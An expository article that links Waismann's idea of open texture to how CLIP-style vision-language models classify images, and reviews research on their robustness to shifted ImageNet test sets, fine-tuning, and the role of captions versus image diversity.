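# Do vision-language models settle new and ambiguous categories through language?

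## Open texture and how vision-language models name things

A vision-language model relates images to text. People use these models to search photographs by description, write captions and sort pictures into categories. Sorting used to require a fixed list of categories and, for each one, photographs that people had labelled by hand. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which instead compares a picture with whatever names the user types in, so users can ask about a category for which nobody has labelled any examples.

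That freedom brings an old problem from the philosophy of language into computer vision. The rules for using a word don't cover every object that might turn up. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in 1945. CLIP and its successors learned words from captions, which record how people have used them so far. When past use doesn't settle whether a word applies to an object, CLIP still returns an answer.

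### Waismann's cat

Waismann introduced open texture in "Verifiability", a paper that attacked the view that the meaning of a statement lies in the method of verifying it. Suppose someone says that there is a cat next door, and a listener goes to look, sees the cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life in conditions where ordinary cats stay dead. The way people have used "cat" does not settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. According to Margalit's summary of the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can fix how a term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage every situation, and so no statement containing the term is ever conclusively verified.

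The philosopher Stewart Shapiro (2025) offers a first approximation of a definition of open texture in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*. A predicate P, a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others, exhibits open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P holds of *a*. The object only has to be possible, so "cat" has open texture today even though no cat has grown to the size of a house. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, borrow an actual case, the word "mother", from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Speakers could long assume that the woman who produced the egg and the woman who bore the child were the same person, until medicine made it possible for them to be different people.

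Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. Speakers already use a vague word such as "heap" or "pink" inconsistently, and they hesitate or disagree over a shade between pink and red even in good light. "Gold" has a steady use but still has open texture, because a metal might one day pass every chemical test for gold and emit an unknown radiation. People can remove most of the vagueness of "tall" by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They cannot remove open texture this way, because they cannot foresee every doubt that might arise. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, goes further and treats open texture as built into empirical concepts themselves, regardless of what we later discover about the world.

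The line between vagueness and open texture is less clear than Waismann made it sound. Shapiro admits that his own definition may not separate them, since on some views of vagueness nothing determines whether "pink" applies to the in-between shade either. His additional test is that cases of open texture typically come "out of the blue". This test is loose, but it is useful for a model that learns from captions, because the training data will contain in-between shades many times, under both names, and will not contain the giant cat.

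Ignorance differs from open texture. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports a test in which five people sorted 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds and could answer "I don't know". They averaged 54% correct. Seeing one sample photograph of each breed raised the average to 76%, and almost all of the gain came on pictures they had been unsure about. A little information helped because the breeds had settled answers that these people didn't know, whereas more photographs of cats would not tell Waismann's listener what to call the giant one.

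Waismann's wording invites the confusion, because his listener wonders whether he can be "absolutely certain". Shapiro and Roberts advise readers to put little weight on such phrases. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces the notion to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had seen, and recommends Wittgenstein's version. He argues that Waismann fails to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, wrongly treats open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and seems to think that only definitions draw boundaries. The last objection bears most directly on image classifiers, since CLIP learned "cat" from captions, which seldom define anything. A model could in principle learn a category's boundary from captions if ordinary use can draw one without a definition, but it would learn little from them if only definitions can.

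Philosophers also disagree about how many words have open texture. Shapiro and Roberts find it plausible that words for artefacts, such as "chair" and "house", have it. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, exempt words for natural kinds, because they think "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the standard samples, which science can discover. If "cat" is such a word, biologists might be able to find out whether the giant is a cat, and the puzzle is only that we don't yet know. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that classification depends on purpose. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. So even for natural kinds, somebody has to choose which scheme a classifier should follow.

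### How CLIP puts a name to a picture

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step processed 32,768 pairs and adjusted the networks so that each picture's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A CLIP-style model is any model that learns by matching images with captions this way.

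The right caption is always in the batch, so training never includes a picture that fits none of the texts. Training also treats only the caption that accompanied the picture on the web as correct, even if another caption in the batch describes it just as well.

To classify a picture, the user writes one text for each category, typically "A photo of a" followed by the name. This finite list of names is the query set. Call the picture x, the text for category k t_k, and a scaling number s. The probability that CLIP assigns to category k is

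p(k|x) = exp(s·cos(x,t_k)) / Σ_j exp(s·cos(x,t_j))

The numerator grows steeply with the match between the picture and name k. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every name in the query set, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training adjusts s, starting from about 14. Radford and colleagues capped s at 100 because training otherwise became unstable.

Suppose someone photographs Waismann's giant and offers the names "cat", "tiger" and "sofa", with invented cosines of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.20. With s = 100, the exponents are 28, 26 and 20. Dividing all three terms by exp(28) leaves 1, exp(−2) = 0.1353 and exp(−8) = 0.0003, which add up to 1.1357. "Cat" therefore gets 1/1.1357, or about 88%, "tiger" about 12% and "sofa" about 0.03%. The cosines for "cat" and "tiger" differ by only 0.02, but "cat" gets more than seven times the probability. At the starting scale of 14, the same cosines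 would have given about 48%, 36% and 16%.

The percentages change when the user edits the list, even though the picture and the model stay the same:

| Name | Cosine | "Cat", "tiger", "sofa" | "Cat" removed | "Giant cat" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| giant cat | 0.30 | not offered | not offered | 86.7% |
| cat | 0.28 | 88.1% | not offered | 11.7% |
| tiger | 0.26 | 11.9% | 99.8% | 1.6% |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.004% |

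If the list lacks "cat", the model labels the animal a tiger with near certainty. If the list includes both "cat" and "giant cat", the figure for "cat" falls to 12%, although a giant cat may well be a cat, because the names share one total of 100% whether or not they exclude one another. A high percentage also does not mean that a name fits the picture well, because the percentages depend only on the differences between cosines. A picture with cosines of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.04 would also yield 88%, 12% and 0.03%, even though it matches none of the three names closely.

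Radford and colleagues found that the labels CLIP could choose from affected how it classified photographs. They had it sort 10,000 faces from the FairFace dataset using labels for race and gender and seven labels that fit none of the pictures, including "animal", "thief" and "criminal". CLIP put 35.0% of children aged three to nine under a crime-related or non-human label. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3%. The share fell from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19 and barely changed for people in their twenties. In a separate test on surveillance camera images, the researchers added at least one caption close to the correct one, such as "parking lot with red car" beside "parking lot with white car". Accuracy dropped from 91.8% to 51.1%.

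Researchers call this way of sorting zero-shot classification. In computer vision, the term used to mean recognising categories of which a model had seen no examples. Radford and colleagues use it more broadly, for tasks on which the model receives no labelled examples, even if the categories appeared many times in pretraining. To cover a broad range of categories, the team collected CLIP's image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, the lexical database that also supplied the categories of ImageNet, the standard test collection for image classifiers. A good zero-shot score on ImageNet is therefore evidence that a model can learn common categories from captions, but not that it can handle new ones. The team also acknowledges that it repeatedly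 checked its scores on full validation sets while developing CLIP, which a strict zero-shot test would rule out.

A multimodal language model also takes images, but it answers in free text. It produces its reply piece by piece, so it isn't limited to a query set. Shown the giant, it could write "an enormous cat" or explain why the case is unclear. Radford and colleagues wrote that CLIP can choose only from the names it is given, which they called a significant restriction compared with captioning. They had tried a captioning model first but dropped it because it learned too slowly.

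A user can still put a list of classes into the prompt, and the effect varies by model. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares results with and without the list. LLaVA-OV scored 62.0% when it answered freely and 43.4% when it had to choose from the list, whereas InternVL3.5 scored 59.2% freely and 64.1% with the list. LLaVA-OV did worse with the list partly because it gave answers that were not on it. When the researchers matched those answers to listed classes by comparing text vectors, its score rose to 52.7%. They matched the free answers in the same way, so scoring those answers also relied on the list. Both models predate 2026, and the gap may differ in the strongest current models.

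### Three kinds of hard case

Accuracy figures lump together failures with quite different causes, and only some of these have anything to do with open texture.

In many failures, the category is familiar and only its appearance is unusual. Radford and colleagues use the example of a banana, which appears in five of the seven collections of unusual images on which they tested CLIP. A person easily recognises a sketch of a banana, but a classifier trained on photographs may not. Effective robustness, a model's accuracy on such images beyond what its accuracy on ordinary images predicts, measures resistance to this kind of failure. Handwritten digits are an extreme example. People have no doubt that a handwritten seven is a seven, but CLIP recognised 88% of the digits in MNIST, a classic test set, and did worse than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels. The team found almost no similar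 images in CLIP's training data.

A category may also be rare in the training data, or absent. On flower species and aircraft variants, zero-shot CLIP scored more than 10 points below a simple classifier built on the features of an older network. Radford and colleagues suspect that such differences come mainly from how much the training data contained about each subject. These categories have correct answers, which a botanist or an aircraft enthusiast could give.

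The remaining cases have no settled answer. Some are borderline cases of vague words, like the shade between pink and red. Others are like the giant cat, where nobody has yet had occasion to use the word. If a test set labels such an object, the label records an annotator's decision, and a model that disagrees is not wrong in the way it is wrong about the banana.

Any competent speaker could correct the model about the banana, and a specialist could correct it about the aircraft. For the giant cat, speakers would first have to decide what to call it. Shapiro and Roberts write that speakers can rule the new case in or out, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms, as English did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

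When CLIP splits its percentages evenly between two names, the cause can be an odd drawing style, thin training data, a real borderline case, or two names that mean the same thing. The percentages do not show which of these it is. The people in the pet experiment could say that they did not know, but the formula has no term for that answer.

### Names, descriptions and rules

The simplest way to use language on a hard case is to give the model a name for the category. The model learns what a name means from captions, so it may associate the name with more than one thing. ImageNet contains both the crane that lifts and the crane that flies, and "boxer" in a collection of pet photographs means a dog, though a text encoder without context could as easily take it for an athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the text helps with "boxer". A name can also be more precise than an example, because a single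 photograph shows many things, and the category could refer to any of them. With names alone, CLIP matched the average performance of a classifier trained on the same image vectors with four labelled photographs per category.

A description lists features, so "a cat as tall as a house" can pick out something that has no name yet if the text encoder combines the parts correctly. Radford and colleagues warn that many visual concepts are hard to specify in text.

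A written rule, by contrast, sets a boundary where usage had none, as the threshold of 1.835 metres does for "tall". If Waismann was right, such rules can remove vagueness but never open texture, a limit lawyers know from H. L. A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in the park. Mathematics may be an exception. Shapiro recounts that mathematicians once had no answer to whether a solid shaped like a picture frame is a polyhedron, and that later definitions at least appear to have left no gap. It is unclear whether words for things in photographs can be defined as completely. In practice, length is also an obstacle, because CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for a rule with exceptions.

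More training pictures ought to help with the sketched banana and the rare aircraft. It is much less obvious that they would help with the giant cat, since captions record how people have already used words. A larger collection might contain a usage that settles a case which had seemed open, or it might lead a model to attach a confident name where speakers have none. Do more data and more language leave fewer cases without a settled answer, or do they only change where classification fails?

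## CLIP's accuracy on shifted ImageNet test sets

Much of the early evidence for CLIP concerns categories whose names people already know how to use. ImageNet has 1,000 of them, including lemons and payphones, and researchers have built other test sets that use the same category names with different pictures. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training images and its test images. In 2021, CLIP lost much less accuracy under such shifts than earlier classifiers did, but training it on ImageNet's labels then removed part of that advantage.

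### Five sets of altered pictures

Five test sets recur in this work, all made of real images rather than digitally distorted ones.

ImageNet-V2, the mildest shift, repeats ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributes the shift to changes in the crowdsourcing. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, embroideries, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 categories.

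ObjectNet consists of photographs that vary in camera angle, object pose and background. Only 113 of its 313 categories overlap with ImageNet, so researchers usually score models on those. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 labelled photographs in 200 categories, collected from Flickr and other sites and kept only if ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, got them wrong.

None of the five test sets is designed to include cases like Waismann's giant cat. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, chose sets whose labels people had checked, and people classify ImageNet-V2 about as accurately as the original ImageNet. Some of ObjectNet's labels are doubtful, but models still lose a lot of accuracy after researchers allow for them. English speakers routinely call an embroidered lemon a lemon, though it is not strictly one, and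 ImageNet-R's labels follow that usage. A better score on these sets therefore means fewer mistakes about cases whose category is already settled.

### Why a drop in accuracy misleads

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test but loses 14 points, while the first loses five. Comparing scores on the shifted test mixes up robustness with general accuracy. Comparing drops has a similar problem, because the expected drop depends on the model's accuracy on the standard test.

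To find out what ordinary models do, they plotted the accuracy of 78 ImageNet classifiers, trained without any special measures for robustness, on the standard test against their accuracy on the shifted test. They scaled both axes with the logit function, ln(a/(1−a)) for an accuracy a, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On this scale the models fall close to a straight line. The fit explains practically all the variation on ImageNet-V2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

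The line gives a baseline β(x), the accuracy on the shifted set to expect from an ordinary model that scores x on the standard set. The effective robustness of a model f is the distance above that baseline:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Fang and colleagues report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6. For a model at 75% on ImageNet, the expected accuracy on ImageNet-V2, β(0.75), is therefore about 0.63. CLIP would score about 0.69, so its effective robustness, ρ, is about 0.69 − 0.63 = 0.06, or six points.

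A six-point loss would be normal for a more accurate model. Suppose for simplicity that the line has a slope of exactly 1, so the shift multiplies every ordinary model's odds of being right by the same number. The odds are 3 to 1 at 75% and about 1.7 to 1 at 63%, so that number is about 0.57. For an ordinary model at 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 5.1 to 1, which is an accuracy of 84%. That model also loses six points, and its effective robustness is zero.

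Effective robustness can also make a bad method look good, since a change that lowers accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets may still move a model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the amount by which the method changes accuracy on the shifted set.

They applied these measures to 204 models before CLIP existed. Methods designed for robustness gave little or no benefit on the natural shifts. Training on far more images was the main exception, but on ImageNet-V2 it reduced the accuracy loss only from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best. The effect was larger on ImageNet-R, where one model trained on extra data reached a ρ of 29.1 points.

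### The 2021 results

Radford and colleagues compared their largest CLIP model with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way, because both score 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP reached that score zero-shot, from the category names alone. The table gives their results as the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly. The CLIP columns come from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), which reprints the results using ImageNet's category names throughout.

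| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP with a classifier fitted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.2 | 75.3 |

CLIP leads by about 6 points on ImageNet-V2 and by 35 or more on each of the other shifted test sets. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, reports that CLIP closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. But on ImageNet-V2, the gap between the standard and shifted scores only halves, from about 12 points to about 6.

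CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because it chooses among 200 categories instead of 1,000, not because paintings and toys are easier to classify than photographs. Taori and colleagues avoid this mismatch by scoring models on only the matching ImageNet categories before comparing the two sets.

ResNet-101's 2.7% on ImageNet-A reflects the test's design as much as the network's ability. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50 had failed on, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and that above this level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. The baseline relating the two scores therefore bends sharply at about ResNet-50's accuracy, and Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their charts for this reason. CLIP's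 77% is still a large improvement, but its 74-point lead over ResNet-101 overstates how much more robust it is in general.

CLIP differs from ResNet-101 in its training images, its size and its use of captions, so the table cannot show which of these raised its accuracy on the shifted test sets. Fang and colleagues later found that CLIP's more varied training images explain almost all of the gain.

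### Fitting the classifier to ImageNet labels

The last column of the table shows CLIP's results after Radford and colleagues kept its image encoder fixed but replaced the category names with a linear classifier, which learned one set of weights per category from ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and by 5.8 on ImageNet-V2, whose pictures were collected by nearly the same procedure. It fell on the other four sets, most of all on ImageNet-R. The average over the five shifted sets went from 73.3% to 71.8%.

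OpenAI presents this as a test of its "cheating hypothesis", that high benchmark scores partly reflect training on the benchmark's own kind of picture, as when a student studies only past exam papers. Across seven shifted datasets, including the five here, the fitted classifier did no better on average than the class names. This fits the hypothesis, and it also means that the classifier learned a good deal about ImageNet's pictures from the 1.28 million labelled photographs, but very little that carried over to sketches or odd camera angles.

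CLIP loses less robustness when a classifier is fitted on fewer labelled photographs. Radford and colleagues fitted classifiers on anything from one labelled photograph per category to the full training set. With 16 per category, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. All the few-shot classifiers were more robust than ordinary models, but this advantage shrank as the number of labels grew and was mostly gone with the full training set.

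### Changing the category names

An ordinary ImageNet classifier can only choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but some test sets use different ones. Two of the seven datasets consist of video frames with broad labels such as "person". ImageNet has no "person" category, so researchers had to compute a score for it from the scores for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", none of which fits a photograph of a woman at a desk.

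Radford and colleagues could give CLIP the category name "person" for videos of people. Replacing ImageNet's names with each dataset's own names raised average effective robustness by about 5 points, with almost all of the gain on a few datasets. Of the five sets in the table, only ObjectNet gained, by 2.3 points, because the other four already use ImageNet's categories. CLIP's use of language clearly helps here, but it does so by correcting a mismatch between two lists of names, since nobody disputed that the people in the videos were people.

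Researchers also adapt the words around the class name to the pictures. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses "This is a sketch of a" before each name on ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of" on ImageNet-R. This requires knowing the pictures' style in advance.

### Keeping robustness through fine-tuning

Companies that use CLIP often fine-tune it by continuing to train the whole network on their own labelled pictures. This usually raises accuracy on similar pictures. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning with training only the last layer, on ten distribution shifts and with pretrained networks that included CLIP. On pictures like those in the training set, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and training only the last layer averaged 83%. On shifted pictures, fine-tuning averaged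 59% and training only the last layer averaged 66%.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes how the network represents the kinds of images it is trained on and leaves its representation of other images mostly unchanged. A small example shows how this causes errors. Suppose the right output is 2a + 2b, where a and b are two properties of an image, and b is zero in every training image. The pretrained network computes a + b, and a final multiplier scales the result.

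If only the multiplier can change, it goes to 2 and the network is right on every picture. If everything can change, and all the weights start at 1, gradual training raises the multiplier and the weight on a together until both are about 1.41 and their product is about 2. The weight on b stays at 1 because no training picture contains any b. The network now computes 2a + 1.41b, which is right on the training pictures but wrong on any picture that contains b.

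Kumar and colleagues suggest training the last layer first and then the whole network, so that the earlier layers change less. Across the ten shifts, this method was 10% more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted pictures and 1% more accurate on familiar ones. They also found that fine-tuning did better than training the last layer alone when the shift was small or the pretrained features were poor.

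A badly initialised last layer can't be the whole problem for CLIP, however. Wortsman and colleagues began with the classifier that CLIP builds from the category names, which is already a good one, and fine-tuning still cost nearly five points on average over the five sets. Their remedy is to average the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_zero-shot + α·θ_fine-tuned

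With α = 0.5 each weight is the midpoint of its old and new values. Averaging two unrelated networks this way usually gives a model no better than a random one. It works here because the fine-tuned network started out as the zero-shot one and has not moved too far. Their own measurements for the largest CLIP model, which differ slightly from those of Radford and colleagues, are as follows:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
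|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model in every row. Wortsman and colleagues think this is because those two models make different mistakes. In a simpler version of the experiment, where they fitted only the last layer, the zero-shot model had the larger gap between its top two scores on most shifted pictures, and the fitted model had the larger gap on ImageNet. The combined model therefore tended to follow whichever was more reliable.

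They also found that ImageNet accuracy is a poor indicator of lost robustness. Two training runs that differed only in step size ended 0.3 points apart on ImageNet, but their accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Someone who fine-tunes CLIP and tests it only on images like those in the training set would not notice the loss.

The full recovery doesn't extend to every CLIP model. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports the same comparison for a smaller one, ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3% but cut ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 65.6% and ImageNet-A from 50.1% to 36.6%. Averaging brought these back to 75.1% and 47.6%, slightly below the original scores. All three versions scored almost zero on images altered slightly to fool them, so robustness to natural shifts gave no protection against deliberate attacks.

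### Newer models

Researchers still use these test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of methods that adjust CLIP while it is in use, uses ImageNet and four of the five. The models tested are often old, though. For example, *The Geometry of Robustness* tests a ViT-B/16 that OpenAI released in 2021.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports "attack success rates" of 6.3% to 9.5% on ImageNet-R for four CLIP-style models from 2023. If these are simply error rates, the models scored roughly 90% to 94%, against 89% for the largest CLIP of 2021. The study concludes that the four handle changes of style about equally well, whatever the size of their training sets or how the images were selected. Two of them, both from the MetaCLIP family, differ mainly in the amount of training data, and the larger set lowered the rate only from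 9.5% to 8.3%. These figures don't show how many similar pictures the models had seen in training, and they don't cover the multimodal language models of 2026, which may do considerably better.

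## The same images with captions and with labels

Fang and colleagues trained networks on the same images with and without captions. They relied partly on this comparison when they attributed CLIP's robustness to its varied training images. They concluded that captions help mainly by making varied images easy to use. Several later researchers think captions matter more, although some of them mean something different by "robustness".

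### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions used in training, the text that users write at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match each picture with its caption.

Earlier experiments by Taori and others had made the number of images an unlikely cause of greater robustness. When researchers train on a random fraction of a dataset, accuracy falls on both the standard and shifted test sets, and the usual relationship between the two accuracies stays the same. The larger datasets that improved robustness in Taori's comparison also contained different images.

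To test the effect of the user's text, the team tried over a hundred variants on an already trained CLIP model. They changed the phrases around the category names, swapped in synonyms, and in some runs surrounded each name with random words. Accuracy varied a lot. Some variants raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because random guesses score equally badly on both kinds of test set, so adding them shrinks the gap between CLIP's two scores.

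To test whether the contrastive loss was responsible, they looked at SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, related methods that learn without text by comparing altered copies of the same picture. Models trained this way on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness, which left the captions and the kinds of images as possible explanations.

### ImageNet's photographs with their original text

Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, where the photographers had added titles, descriptions and tags. ImageNet's 2012 release omits this text, but an older release lists each picture's web address. Fang and colleagues started from the older release's 14.2 million addresses, kept the Flickr photographs in the 1,000 standard categories and retrieved their text. They then removed pictures outside the 2012 training set and profane captions, which left 463,622 photographs, a little over a third of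 that set. They called the result ImageNet-Captions.

The text includes the category's name for 94% of the photographs. It otherwise reads like ordinary web text and often gives little information about what the picture shows. One payphone photograph is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and its description begins "I might have a thing with telephones".

Since every photograph now had both a label and a caption, the team trained a small CLIP on the captions and the same image encoder architecture, a ResNet-50, on the labels. They also trained label models on fractions of the data, which allows comparisons between models of similar ImageNet accuracy. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly.

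| Test set | Captions, all photographs | Labels, 30% of photographs | Labels, 40% of photographs | Labels, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.5 | 29.3 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 40.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| ObjectNet | 9.1 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 |

When trained on all the photographs, the label model was much more accurate than the caption model. A fairer test of robustness compares the caption model with two label models, one that scored higher on ImageNet and one that scored lower. Interpolating between those two gives an expected average of about 12.1% over the four shifted sets, and the caption model averages 11.7%. It does somewhat better than expected on ObjectNet and somewhat worse on the other three. All of these models are weak, and a score of 2.7% on sketches leaves little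 room to detect a difference. Still, none comes close to the 60% that OpenAI's CLIP reached on the same sketches.

Half a million captions might be too few to learn language from, so the team took the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and trained a new image encoder against it. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness did not improve.

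They also replaced each Flickr caption with a phrase such as "A photo of a" followed by the label. The model then scored 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly above the 48.7% of the label-trained classifier. When they added the Flickr text back after the phrase, accuracy fell to 34.7%. Most of what the photographers had written therefore made the model worse at sorting pictures into ImageNet's categories.

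### A robust classifier without a language model

If robustness comes from varied training images, a network trained on them should be robust even without a text encoder. Fang and colleagues tested this on YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet classifiers.

The team started with a network trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories and their synonyms. If a caption contained exactly one category, they gave the picture that label, and otherwise they discarded the picture. This left 1.69 million labelled pictures, 11.4% of the set, and they fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier.

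It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

The procedure still depends on captions, but only to search them for a string of letters. The search found no pictures for 47 categories, including "guinea pig" and "crane bird". The finished classifier can also use only the categories it was fine-tuned on, whereas CLIP accepts any name a user types. The experiment therefore shows that robustness doesn't need a language model, but asking about unlabelled categories still does.

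The researchers conclude that language affects robustness only indirectly. Pictures on the web already come with captions, so nobody has to sort them into a consistent set of categories. This makes it practical to train on hundreds of millions of varied images.

Later work also found no robustness gain from captions, but it did find a direct benefit on some tasks that require telling similar things apart. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two identical networks on the same 10 million pictures, one with CLIP's method and the other with DINO, which uses images alone. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's image vectors. On ImageNet-V2 the CLIP version scored 53.0% and the DINO version 53.5%. CLIP scored 74.7% on car models and DINO 54.1%, and on bird species they scored 52.3% and 43.0%. DINO was slightly ahead on flowers. Captions often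 name a car's model, which may be why they help a network separate cars that look alike. ImageNet-V2 tests only a mild shift, so the experiment provides little evidence about sketches or paintings.

Liu and colleagues also built each network into LLaVA, a multimodal language model. The two versions performed about equally on most tasks, but on reading text inside pictures, the one with CLIP's vectors scored 47.5% and the other 40.0%.

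### What captions add

*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) is mostly consistent with this account, despite its title. Feuer and colleagues also turned captions into labels by searching them for category names, and compared the resulting classifiers with CLIP-style models. On pictures from two web collections, LAION and CC12M, the classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style models, but on YFCC they were always less robust. Fang's team had first trained on all the YFCC images without text, which may explain why their classifier was about as robust as the CLIP-style model.

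Captions did have one clear advantage, in that they let a model learn something useful about its test categories from pictures of other things. Feuer and colleagues tested models on 100 ImageNet categories, then added 3.9 million YFCC pictures to the training data, most of them of other things. The CLIP-style model's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.8%, and its average on the shifted sets rose from 21.7% to 32.7%. The extra categories hurt the label-trained classifier, whose accuracy fell from 80.1% to 55.3%, and from 33.3% to 17.9% on the shifted sets.

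Feuer and colleagues found the same pattern when they deleted every caption word that the test did not use. Accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and average accuracy under shift fell from 21.7% to 17.7%. The share of accuracy that the model kept under the shift barely changed, from 38% to 37%, so the extra words made the model more accurate without making it proportionally more robust. This parallels Fang's result, and Feuer and colleagues write that captions work "primarily" indirectly, as a way of filtering data.

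Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute Fang's conclusion. They prove in a simplified mathematical model that contrastive training can beat training on labels even on the same images, if the captions are detailed enough.

Their main example is a set of photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. The variable c measures how cow-like the animal in a picture looks, and g measures how grassy the background is. Cows vary a lot, so c for a cow has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Grass looks much the same everywhere, so g is close to 1 on grass and close to −1 elsewhere. A classifier trained on labels relies on the grass because it is the more consistent clue. When the background is misleading, the classifier is right at most a third of the time.

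Contrastive training with detailed captions requires distinguishing one cow on grass from another, since each picture must match its own caption. In the model, this makes the score for "cow" roughly 2c + g. For a cow on a beach, g is −1, so the score is positive when c exceeds 0.5, which happens 69% of the time. If the captions contain only "cow" and "grass", with no description of the animal, the score becomes c + g. The score for the cow on the beach is then positive only when c exceeds 1, which happens half the time.

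Captions can also help by describing things other than the labelled object. If every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a classifier trained on those labels learns green as a defining feature of trees. A caption that mentions the bare tree behind a wolf corrects this by providing an example of a tree without leaves, which the label "wolf" omits.

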